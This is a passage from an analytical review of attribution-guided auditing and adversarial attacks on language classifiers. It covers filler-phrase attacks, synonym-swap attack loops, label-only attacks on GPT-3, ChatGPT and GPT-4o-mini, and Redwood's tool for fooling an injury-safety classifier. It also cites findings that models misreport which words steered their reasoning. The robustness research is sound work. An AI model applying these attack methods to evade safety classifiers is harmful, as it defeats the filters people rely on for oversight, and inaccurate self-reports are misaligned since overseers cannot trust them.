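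Removing words also caused failures. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and without "at" the system chose a different operation and got the answer wrong. The researchers listed such stop words by hand and deleted them from the questions the system had answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 28.5%, a loss of about 15% of the right answers. This could easily happen in practice, since people often type queries like "top ethnicity" into a search box.

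The system selected operations even when the question was empty and the table was its only input. About 36.9% of the operations it selected for real questions were the same as those it selected for an empty one. On 68 tables, the program it selected for an empty question excluded the last row, and the column names with high attribution scores included "rank", "gold", "silver", "bronze" and "nation". Medal tables often end with a row of totals, so excluding the last row is usually sensible. But the column names triggered the exclusion, and they are the same whether or not a table has a totals row. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that the system learned the rule from medal tables in its training data, and predict that it will fail on tables without totals. They did not measure how often this failure occurs.

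### Reading comprehension

The third system answered questions about paragraphs. Mudrakarta and colleagues used it to study Jia and Liang's attacks, which add a distracting sentence to the paragraph. They first read 100 of these attacks alongside the attributions. Attacks tended to work when the added sentence changed a question word that had little influence on the system's answer. For example, one question asked whose place Kubiak took after a certain Super Bowl. "Super" had a low attribution score, and an added sentence about a "Champ Bowl" changed the answer. Attacks tended to fail when the added sentence lacked a question word with a high score. A sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not change the answer to a question about Victoria's rank in Australia, because the system was relying on "Australia".

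They then checked this pattern on 1,000 attacks against questions that the system had answered correctly. Of these, 508 succeeded. The success rate was 37% when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 60% for the other attacks. The totals imply that these groups contained about 400 and 600 attacks respectively, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

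However, similarity to the question could explain part of this result, because a sentence that keeps more of the question's words looks more like an answer, regardless of those words' attribution scores. Comparing sentences that lack a high-scoring noun with sentences that lack a low-scoring one would isolate the effect of attribution.

The finding also suggests that failed attacks can be repaired by putting the high-scoring word back. The paper gives five examples where this worked. "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not distract the system from a question about the Count of Melfi, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. In three of the five, the researchers also moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph, so the restored word may not fully explain why those attacks succeeded.

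### How strong the 2018 evidence is

The pooled results make the attacks look stronger than any one of them was. Each attempt added to the pool can lower accuracy but not raise it, because the system must answer the question correctly every time. In the table experiment, the researchers pooled eight attacks (four phrases in two positions) but only four controls. Even without pooling, though, the weakest attack phrase lowered accuracy more than the strongest control in both systems.

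The choice of phrases is a bigger concern. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote them by hand and do not report how many they tried. Two of the three image attacks are nearly the same phrase. They used only five control phrases across the two systems, and most were shorter than the attacks, so length may explain some of the difference. They also did not compare their choices with words picked at random. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) later made that comparison for automated attacks and found that choosing words by attribution was more effective.

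The experiments show brittleness more clearly than overfitting. The systems answered new questions from the same datasets about as well as their developers expected, so they had not just memorised their training questions. Reliance on row order looks like a shortcut, but the effect of "in not many words" could have several causes, including that few people begin a question that way.

All three systems are now obsolete, but the workflow has lasted. Their developers trained each system for a single task, on far less text than is used to train current language models, so we can infer little from the accuracy figures about models in use today.

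### Questions from blind users

In *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, Halbe (2020) repeated the filler attack on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. Many of the questions cannot be answered, often because the photograph is unsuitable, and a system can reply "unanswerable".

VizWiz was too small to give reliable scores for generic words, so Halbe computed attributions with a different model on a larger dataset. The high-scoring words were "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how". Halbe put them into conversational phrases and tried these on two systems trained on VizWiz. One was Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz competition:

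| Phrase added before the question | Pythia's accuracy | Share of questions it called unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 58% |
| "guide me on this" | 47.8% | 74% |
| "answer this for me" | 46.3% | 83% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 44.7% | 85% |
| "what is the answer to" | 43.5% | 86% |
| "in not many words" | 42.3% | 91% |
| The last two together | 38.2% | 97% |

Pythia's accuracy with an empty question was 35.4%, only slightly below its accuracy under the strongest attack. A blind person who phrased a request politely could be told that a good photograph was unusable. Other errors were more misleading. When "in not many words" was added to the front of a question about the colour of a fruit, Pythia answered "1", as if the question had asked for a number.

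The phrases came from one model's attributions and damaged two others, which suggests that the weakness was not limited to one network. But Halbe used no control phrases. "Answer this for me" had been a control in 2018, but Halbe counted it as an attack because "this" had a high score. Pythia lost 6.7 points when this phrase was added and 10.7 with "in not many words". On the second system, which had the same design as the 2018 image system, the drops were 2.9 and 4.3 points. Much of the damage may have come from adding any unfamiliar phrase.

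The systems did better on overstability. When Halbe replaced words with low-scoring ones that changed the meaning, they usually answered "unanswerable", whereas the 2018 system had mostly kept its original answer. Pythia also rejected over 90% of absurd questions, such as which country's flag was in a photograph without a flag. These results are less impressive than they look, because Pythia also called 58% of ordinary questions unanswerable. Still, these systems can respond sensibly to nonsense by declining to answer, which the 2018 system could not do.

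### A name, two punctuation marks and a number

Several smaller audits found suspicious words but did less to test them. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to tell what type of answer a question called for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most of the high-scoring phrases made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the name "charles" also scored highly for the yes/no type. The researchers called this an undesirable correlation but did not test it by putting "charles" into questions about dates or swapping it for another name, so nobody knows whether the name could have changed a prediction. They also warn that it is hard to tell whether a strange attribution comes from a flaw in the model or in the attribution method.

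In *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022) studied classifiers that decide whether a document contains the answer to a question, in English, Finnish and Japanese. Integrated gradients gave the full stop and the comma some of the highest scores for "answerable", and the question mark and the dash the highest for "unanswerable". They then took examples that the model had correctly classified as answerable and replaced every full stop with a question mark and every comma with a dash. The model's confidence fell on many of these examples, and its prediction flipped on some.

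They computed attributions for only five examples of each class because they had limited computing power. Their attack also changed the punctuation throughout whole documents, which blurs where sentences end. Without a control, such as swapping in other punctuation marks, the drop could come from damaged sentence structure as easily as from the model's reliance on full stops.

*Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) favours the structural explanation for a different model, a detector of machine-written text that did worse when punctuation was missing. Integrated gradients also gave substantial scores to clauses and repeated verbs, and the paper concludes that the detector had not overfitted to punctuation alone. These scores are weak evidence against overfitting to punctuation, because a model can rely on both sentence structure and commas.

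In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) ranked the words in a whole training set by how often and how strongly they went with one label. They treated the top 5% as suspicious; these were mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's highest-scoring word came from this group in 25.3% of examples, and at least one of its top three did in 66.0%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the figures were 10.8% and 31.4%.

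In one example, the first sentence says that something is equivalent to raising national saving to 19, and the second says that national savings are 18 now. The correct label was "contradiction", but the model predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and "18" had a high score.

Function words and punctuation make up a large part of any English sentence, so a randomly picked word would often fall into the suspicious group too. The percentages mean little without that baseline rate. The researchers also applied integrated gradients only to the final classifier, which reads BERT's output for each token. By then, BERT has already mixed information from the surrounding words into each token's output, so a high score for "18" may be partly due to its neighbours.

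### Masking suspicious words in hospital notes

An audit can also lead to a repair. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a version of BERT to predict from clinical notes whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. Their data covered 1,956 operations, 438 of them followed by next-day discharge. SHAP gave high scores to "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Staff sometimes write "anticipate discharge tomorrow" on the day of the operation, so the model could copy their decision without using information about the patient's condition.

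Cho and colleagues masked the high-scoring discharge words in the training notes, retrained the model, and tested both versions on unaltered notes. The Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, improved from 0.093 to 0.071. The model became slightly worse at ranking patients, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.88 to 0.85. It identified 57% of the next-day discharges, down from 68%.

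These changes suggest that the first model relied on the discharge words, but Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try masking random words, which might have had a similar effect. They masked only words already on their own list of discharge terms, so they could use the attributions to confirm a suspicion but not to add an unexpected word to the list. They also concede that some of the masked language was legitimate clinical planning. Relying on that language is a shortcut if the hospital wants an independent judgement of the patient's readiness, but not if it wants a forecast of what its staff will do.

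### Current models: starting from known failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, reversed the order of the 2018 audit. They started with wrong answers from small, open Qwen3 language models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) and looked for the words responsible. The answers came from four standard benchmarks covering instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming.

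For each failure, they located the first wrong token and found an alternative that would have corrected the model's output. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input words. This method passes the difference back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. A positive score means that a word pushed the model towards the wrong token, and a negative score means that it pushed towards the alternative.

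The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant words. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model wrote a comma, and the word "commas" in the prompt did not make the comma less likely. In a larger model, the same word had a clear negative score. The second pattern was too much weight on irrelevant words, which was especially common in programming and agent tasks. Masking the top-scoring tokens, about two per case on average, was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

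When Tan and colleagues gave the instruction-following failures to larger models, the words of the instruction counted more strongly against the error in the cases the larger models got right, but their scores hardly changed in the cases the models still got wrong. This links low scores on an instruction with failure to follow it, although the researchers assigned the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" from their own reading of each case.

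The researchers could apply the method to only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, or about 196 of 926 overall, because many failures had no single wrong token with a clear alternative. Even among the failures they could analyse, many mathematical errors remained unexplained, including one where the model got a digit wrong in calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20.

### Current models: choices that depend on the wording

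*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024; revised November 2026) audits models that stand in for human customers in market research. In a typical prompt, the model chooses between flight A ($200, five hours) and flight B ($350, two hours) by answering with a single letter. The paper tests four recent open models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and two versions of Google's Gemma 4.

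Innocuous changes had large effects. Adding four invisible characters raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, which changed its preferred answer. Five blank lines lowered the smaller Gemma model's probability from 0.915 to 0.593.

Mohammadi then split the prompt into 49 pieces and estimated a Shapley value for each, using a prompt with every word replaced by a placeholder as the baseline. For Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together accounted for 11.2% of the total absolute Shapley value. The most influential piece was the "B" at the end of the instruction to answer A or B.

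The models were not overstable, although the reasoning of 2018 would have predicted it from such low scores on the meaningful words. In the ten versions of the question where one flight was better on price or travel time and no worse on the other, all four models chose that flight every time, with a probability above 0.9. Removing a single price or travel time from the full prompt also moved Muse Glimmer's answer several times as much as the Shapley value suggested. The Shapley value averages over prompts in which most words are missing, and a lone price means little in those prompts. A low score can therefore reflect the artificial prompts used to compute it. Changing the price tests more directly whether the model uses it.

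An auditor who tests a single wording of a question can wrongly conclude that a word has a dependable effect. In a further experiment, putting "only" in front of "$200" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight, as a marketer would hope. But when Mohammadi repeated the test in 1,024 rewordings of the same question, "only" raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

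Scoring all 49 pieces took about 50,000 runs of the model, while testing one change takes two. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also attributes the problem to combinations of words. It uses these combinations to measure the prompt sensitivity of 50 open models, and reports that supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) reduces this sensitivity.

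### Current models: influential words that should not matter

The best-controlled recent audit covers models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted one word at a time and recorded how the model's predictions changed. They then asked the same model whether deleting each word would make a difference.

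When deleting a word changed the most likely next word, the models often still answered that the deleted word had no influence. The rate of these wrong answers was 31% to 80% for two Qwen-3.5 models, depending on the model and dataset, and 11% to 46% for two Gemma-3 models. Some of the changes in probability were small. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most likely next word. Human raters reviewed 150 influential words whose influence one of the Qwen models had denied, and agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning.

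To find out whether such words did any harm, Jiang and colleagues scored each word of the prompt by how much its deletion changed the probability of the whole response. They then suppressed one word by setting its stored representations to zero, and had the model answer again. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| What they suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
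|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| A random candidate word | 73.5% | 84.2% |
| The most influential word | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| The most influential word that the model judged necessary | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| A fixed list of function words | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| The most influential word that the model judged irrelevant | 81.2% | 87.8% |

Suppressing the most influential word badly hurt performance, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. The gain came from suppressing words that scored high but were judged irrelevant, the same combination Mudrakarta and colleagues applied by eye. Averaged over five benchmarks, the gain was 3.9 points for the smallest model and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the other three.

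The model's instructions biased its judgement by stating that function words are almost always filler. Suppressing a fixed list of function words, without any attribution, gave 3.5 of the 8.9 points that Qwen-3.5-4B gained on GSM8K. Some of the words the method suppressed may not have been innocuous, because they included negations, which can reverse the meaning of a problem. The method also needs access to the model's stored representations, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to closed models.

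## Attack experiments: does attribution help find failures faster?

The audits show that attribution can suggest inputs on which a model fails. But swapping words at random also finds failures, so a tester might have found the same ones just as quickly without attribution. Automated attacks can settle this, because a program can run the same search with and without attribution scores and count how many times it runs the model in each case.

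### How the automated attacks work

Most attacks on text classifiers follow the same loop:

1. Score every word in a text that the model classifies correctly.
2. Take the highest-scoring word and list possible replacements, usually synonyms.
3. Discard replacements that change the meaning or the grammar too much, according to automatic checks such as the similarity of the two texts' embeddings.
4. Run the model on the remaining versions, and keep the one that most lowers its confidence in the right label.
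5. If the label has not changed, move on to the next word.

The scores save time because a text can be edited in so many ways. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of W words with T replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with ten replacements each, that is more than 10²⁰. A greedy search, which tries every replacement for every unchanged word before making each change, needs up to 2,100 runs of the model. Scoring the 20 words by deletion and then changing them in order of score needs at most 220.

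TextFooler, a widely used attack, scores words in this way. If deleting a word already changes the label, its formula, which *BufferSearch* (2023) sets out, adds a second term for the change in confidence in the new label. (Attacks on safety-trained chat models usually search for strings to add to a prompt, which raises separate questions.)

### Influence ranking against random order

Researchers who propose a new attack often also loosen the rules about permitted replacements, and looser rules alone raise the success rate. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) therefore calls for comparisons in which every attack chooses from the same altered texts.

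Yoo and colleagues ran such a comparison on BERT and on an older type of network, an LSTM. The tasks were to classify Yelp reviews and film reviews, and, for BERT only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset). Replacements came from nearby word embeddings or from one of two dictionaries, HowNet and WordNet. The table gives some of the results for BERT, with the average number of runs per successful attack in brackets:

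| Task and source of replacements | Random order | Order by gradient norm | Order by deletion | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, embeddings | 29.9% (61) | 33.2% (55) | 33.7% (189) | 39.5% (810) |
| Yelp, WordNet | 53.9% (118) | 53.7% (94) | 54.3% (238) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Yelp, HowNet | 72.3% (279) | 77.6% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Film reviews, HowNet | 48.8% (49) | 56.6% (46) | 53.6% (59) | 78.6% (214) |
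| SNLI, HowNet | 82.6% (30) | 68.4% (25) | 84.8% (47) | 87.3% (77) |

Deletion beat random order in 14 of the 15 combinations of model, task and source, but the median gain was only 1.7 percentage points, and the large gains all came with HowNet. The gradient norm had a median gain of 1.0 point, and on SNLI with HowNet it did 14 points worse than random order. Order affects success as well as speed, probably because the meaning checks limit how much the text can differ from the original, and each change uses up some of that limit.

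These success rates come from searches with no limit on model runs. When Yoo and colleagues imposed limits, random order and the gradient norm were ahead at first, because deletion uses one run per word before it tries any replacement. Deletion overtook random order at all but the smallest limits. Greedy search, which measures the effect of each replacement directly instead of using attribution, overtook deletion and random order on the two review tasks once the limit was high enough. A ranking is therefore most useful when a tester can run the model only a moderate number of times, especially if the texts are long.

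### When the model returns only a label

Deletion scores require the model's confidence, but many commercial systems return only a label. Removing one word seldom changes the label, so nearly every word would score zero. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead scores words with LIME, which can work from labels alone, using as many masked copies as the text has tokens. It then searches through synonyms for the high-scoring words.

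They also ran their attack on BERT with words in random order. Both versions had a limit of 1,000 runs per text and used far fewer on average:

| Dataset | Success in random order | Success in LIME order | Average runs, random order | Average runs, LIME order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 30.1% | 39.3% | 157 | 153 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 32.1% | 36.5% | 148 | 133 |

Attribution helped when the attacks were compared at the same number of runs, including those LIME used. The gain over rival attacks was smaller. With a limit of 100 runs, the attack succeeded on 29.2% of the MR reviews, compared with 27.0% for the best of four other label-only attacks. Zhu and colleagues also report that LIME has no significant advantage over deletion when the attacker can see confidence scores.

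The attack also worked on larger models. In a sample of 100 film reviews, it succeeded within 100 runs per review on 61% with GPT-3 and 25% with the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The altered texts mostly kept their meaning. Human judges gave the expected label to 76.7% of the altered texts from successful attacks on BERT, compared with 81.2% of the original reviews.

However, neither experiment looked for the kind of fault the 2018 audits found. Yoo and colleagues never changed common function words such as "the", and Zhu and colleagues filtered them out before scoring. The top-ranked words that remain are mostly meaningful ones like "excellent", which should influence the verdict. If replacing "excellent" with a synonym changes the verdict, the model is brittle, but it was right to rely on "excellent". To find a word like "Friday", an attack has to search for influential words that should not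 matter.

### Reusing the words behind past mistakes

Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024), in *XAI-Attack*, looked for such words by starting from the model's errors. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled texts that it has not seen in training, and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Apply LIME or SHAP to each error, and take the word that most supports the wrong label.
3. Optionally, drop words that also support correct predictions, or that change a suspiciously large share of predictions, because adding them may really change the meaning.
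4. Put each remaining word in front of texts that the model got right, and keep the texts whose label changes.

Step 4 tests whether a word that misled the model once will mislead it elsewhere. The main target was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five standard tasks. In one example, the model classified "not only unfunny, but downright repellent" as negative, but adding "enjoy" to the start changed its prediction to positive. In a question-answering task, adding the letter "q" changed a prediction.

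The researchers then looked up some of the most effective words in the SST-2 film-review data:

| Word | Predictions it changed | Training examples, negative and positive | Validation examples, negative and positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| strain | 1,511 to negative | 70 and 36 | 3 and 0 |
| pedestrian | 778 to negative | 13 and 3 | 1 and 0 |
| earnest | 397 to positive | 42 and 96 | 0 and 3 |
| provides | 260 to positive | 3 and 63 | 0 and 3 |

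"Provides" is a convincing case because it expresses no opinion but nearly always appeared in positive examples. Bayer and colleagues also describe the other words as neutral, which is harder to accept for "pedestrian", since a critic who calls a film pedestrian means it is dull. They argue that the validation data hide the training data's bias because they share it. That is a reasonable guess, but three or fewer validation examples per word are too few to confirm it.

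Two annotators checked 100 original and 100 altered texts for each task. On SST-2, their agreement with the expected labels fell from 87.9% to 75.3%, so the added word may have changed the correct label in a fair number of cases. On two of the six test sets, agreement was higher for the altered texts than for the originals.

Many of the examples also fooled other models trained on the same data. On the altered SST-2 texts, a second DistilBERT got 19.4% right, BERT 34.2%, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, 61.8%. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data rather than from one network's training run.

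Bayer and colleagues measured how much the examples helped when added to the training data. They did not report a success rate because they think it is a poor measure of an attack's quality. On a separate adversarial benchmark for detecting duplicate questions, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 78.2%, compared with 74.4% for examples from BAE and 61.5% for BERT-Attack, two methods that choose words by deletion. When they used SHAP instead of LIME, accuracy fell below the starting point on two of the six test sets, so the choice of attribution method clearly mattered. But the experiment did not include randomly chosen prefixes or count runs of the model, so we cannot tell whether LIME found the misleading words faster than guessing would have.

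### Writing new texts around influential words

Attacks that swap synonyms or add stray prefixes often produce odd text. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) tried to find failures that could occur in ordinary use. They scored words with LIME or integrated gradients, then trained GPT-2, a small text generator, to write a whole text from a few high-scoring words and a label. They made adversarial examples by giving GPT-2 the words with the opposite label.

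The targets were a RoBERTa classifier for hate speech and a DeBERTa classifier for whether one statement follows from another. Three crowd workers judged each of 150 examples per method:

| Method | Hate speech: natural | Hate speech: fooled the model | Statements: natural | Statements: fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 57% | 57% |
| HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 64% | 33% |
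| GPT-2 with LIME | 67% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-2 with integrated gradients | 73% | 21% | 89% | 27% |

The generated texts were the most natural, but they fooled the models far less often than TextFooler's. This may be partly because TextFooler keeps running the classifier until the label changes, whereas GPT-2 writes its text without running it again. Every method in the table uses an influence score, computed by deletion, gradients or LIME, so the table has no baseline without one. Giving GPT-2 random words from the same texts would have shown what the scores contributed.

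### Two attacks from 2025

In *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*, Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025) used LIME, SHAP or Captum, a library of attribution methods, to choose which words to replace, then asked a small language model for synonyms that fitted the context. They attacked BERT, DistilRoBERTa and XLNet, fine-tuned to classify hate speech, film reviews and emotions in dialogue. With LIME, BERT's F1 score on one set of film reviews fell from 83.9 to between 61.8 and 73.3, depending on which model supplied the synonyms.

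They included a random control, in which they replaced two randomly chosen words with synonyms. The figures are the share of texts whose predicted label changed:

| Source of synonyms | Dataset | High-scoring words | Two random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | RECCON (dialogue) | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SST-2 (film reviews) | 15.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RECCON | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SST-2 | 17.3% | 3.9% |

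The guided attack did better every time, but it also changed a larger share of the words. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues report a combined metric that multiplies the success rate by a factor that shrinks as that share grows. Dividing the combined metric by the success rate gives a factor of about 0.66 for the guided attack on SST-2 and 0.71 for the random one. The random attack also needed no model runs to choose its words, whereas LIME needs many. A matched control would change the same number of words as the guided attack and use the saved runs to try other random choices.

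Some successful attacks also changed the meaning of the text. In one published example, "a moving and not infrequently breathtaking film" became "an captivating and not occasionally stunning film". "Not infrequently" means often, but "not occasionally" has little clear meaning, so the change in the model's answer was partly justified.

In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) tried a harder task, to make a model assign a text to a particular wrong category. They computed SHAP scores on a small set of texts and ranked each word by its score for the correct category minus its score for the chosen wrong one. They then replaced high-ranking words with synonyms, or deleted letters from them, in a separate test set. One attack on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini changed "the state" to "the commonwealth" in a news item about New York's schools, and the model's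 answer switched from world news to business.

Few attacks worked. Replacing words with synonyms changed BERT's classification of 2.3% of English news items and GPT-4o-mini's classification of 7.7%. On Polish Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in only 0.3% of cases. Ranking by the difference in scores helped steer BERT, which assigned news items to the chosen category in 2.3% of cases, compared with 0.7% when the ranking ignored the target. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 3.0% and 2.5%, and for OpenChat, an open model, this ranking made no difference.

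Gniewkowski and colleagues conclude that their strategy succeeds about as often as brute force with far fewer runs, and that brute force can produce up to 500 times as many candidates to test. But they give no success rate for a brute-force or random search. The number of candidates is only an upper limit on the runs needed, since a tester could stop at the first success. Some of GPT-4o-mini's answers might also have changed if synonyms had replaced words chosen at random, since it got 15% of the unaltered news items wrong.

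Only the two earlier attack experiments with random ordering compare attribution with chance for equal effort. Attribution did better in both, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The experiments also provide little evidence about the strongest current models, since the newest commercial model they targeted dates from 2024.

### Redwood's injury classifier

People can look for failures that no synonym list would reach, and attribution might help them decide where to look. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a tool for this purpose. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment with it.

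The task was to continue a story without injuring any characters. A text generator took three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier, a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if that probability was above a threshold. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, including illness and death. The researchers treated any injurious sentence that got past the classifier as a catastrophe and wanted such failures to be extremely rare.

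They did this by adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and adding them to its training data. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages by hand and watched the classifier's score as they edited. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. For the third, the researchers gave the contractors an interface with two aids:

- Yellow highlighting marked the tokens most likely to affect the classifier's output. The score behind it was the gradient norm.
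- Clicking on a token, or between two tokens, opened a list of replacements or insertions. Another language model proposed words that fitted the gap, and the software sorted them by how much each one lowered the injury score.

Contractors could also type freely. They could submit a passage once its score dropped below a set level, as long as the passage still described an injury.

In a small comparison, contractors attacked the classifier with and without these aids, both before and after adversarial training. The table shows the average time per adversarial example, with 95% confidence intervals:

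| Classifier | Without the aids | With the aids |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The aids cut the time to find a failure by 35% before training and 41% after it, and the intervals do not overlap. This is direct evidence that the interface as a whole helped people find failures faster. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without the aids.

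Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to fool the classifier but had no visible effect on ordinary stories. In a random test set, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious sentences before the training and two after.

### What the researchers later corrected

The team later wrote that its first public announcement had been too positive. The team had wanted a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but adversarial training neither reduced the rate of random failures nor removed the flagrant ones. After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tool for around 40 minutes to build a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold of about 0.18%.

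The contractors' examples were mostly borderline. In a typical one, the reader has to infer that somebody's throat was cut the day before. The team thought this was partly its own fault, because telling contractors to push the score as low as possible encouraged them to make the injury hard to see. It also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the tool's output, so the longer times after training may overstate how robust the classifier had become.

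The corrections concern the classifier more than the tool. The team still thought its attack tools were strong and guessed they would save even more time on flagrant failures. Producing the passage above meant repeatedly replacing words with the best suggestion on the list, which would have been painstaking by hand. But the team had not tested the highlighting separately from the suggestions, which Ziegler and colleagues had left to future work.

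### Casper's objection and his exception

Stephen Casper, a researcher who has written critically about interpretability methods, doubts that attribution is much use for finding faults. An attribution describes which parts of one input influenced the model, so it helps little in predicting what the model will do on very different inputs. He also argues that a tester could learn the same things by looking at how the model handles test examples and noting which features go with which outputs. He knew of no study that had compared the two approaches.

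The objection partly applies to the attack that reused words from past mistakes. A developer could have found "provides" by counting words in the training data, where it appears in 63 positive examples and 3 negative ones. But counting would also turn up many words that appear mostly in one class but don't affect the model's predictions, and it wouldn't show which words do. LIME may have shortened the list. Inserting each word into new texts then showed which ones had an effect, and a tester could have done the same with words from a count.

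Casper made an exception for Redwood's experiment, the one case he knew of where attribution had helped people learn something new about a model. He added that the experiment took a lot of human effort and that the search stayed close to existing examples.

Inspecting test examples would have been a much slower way to find failures than using Redwood's tool. The test set contained about 100,000 passages, and people had to label each one at least twice to uncover two or three failures per classifier. Contractors found a failure in 13 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes without it, so most of the advantage over inspection came from deliberately searching for failures.

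The remaining seven minutes could be due to the highlighting, the suggestions or both, but the suggestions probably account for most of that time. The highlighting showed where a change might matter, but not what to change the word to, and a gradient norm cannot show whether a given replacement would raise or lower the score. The suggestions provided both pieces of information because they came from running the classifier on actual replacements. A contractor could have used them without any highlighting, by clicking on one word after another. In the automated comparison by Yoo and colleagues, ordering words by gradient norm typically added about one point to the success rate over random order.

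That comparison is only a rough guide, because contractors do not choose words at random. Someone trying to disguise a stabbing will look at "stabbed" first, with or without a highlight. Highlighting would help most where the influential word is one that nobody would suspect. Measuring its value would require four groups of contractors: one with neither aid, one with highlighting alone, one with suggestions alone, and one with both. Redwood ran only the first and last of these conditions. Without the other two, the experiment supports the use of interactive search tools but is weak evidence for attribution, so Casper's exception was too generous.

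### Why a successful attack does not prove faithfulness

Many tests of faithfulness assume that an attribution is faithful if changing the word it picks reverses the prediction. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) examine a test that masks words in order of their attribution scores, highest first, until the predicted label changes, and records the share of words masked, C/N. The fidelity score is 1 minus the average share, so it is high when masking a few top-ranked words is enough to change the label.

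Crothers and colleagues point out that this procedure closely resembles an attack, so the same outcome can be taken as evidence of a good explanation or of a bad model. They compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic Wikipedia comments, which had nearly equal F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. BERT's fidelity score was 30.4 and RoBERTa's was 11.8, mainly because RoBERTa kept its original label throughout the masking on 86% of comments, while BERT did so on only 9%. RoBERTa's behaviour was usually correct, since about 91% of the comments were harmless and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. Its low fidelity score may therefore reflect a robust model rather than poor attributions.

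Masking also produces text unlike anything in the training data. A sentiment model rated one example, which begins with "The beautiful images and solemn words", as positive with 99.1% confidence. Masking the three highest-scoring words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered this to 71.7%. Masking two more words raised it to 94.8%, although there was very little left to judge. Crothers and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of masked texts moved further from those of normal texts as more words were masked. A change of label at that stage may result from the strange input, and may not show how the model used the words in the original.

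A swap has a different problem, because the new word has its own influence. Suppose a review contains "plot" and "the", and the four-word model gives it a logit of −1.5, so the verdict is negative. A faulty attribution method ranks "the" as the most influential word, although it has no effect on the logit. An attacker who trusts the method replaces "the" with "Friday", which raises the logit to 1.5 and makes the verdict positive. The attack has exposed a real weakness, but the attribution was wrong. The automated attacks try up to 50 replacements for each word, so even a badly chosen word has many chances to succeed.

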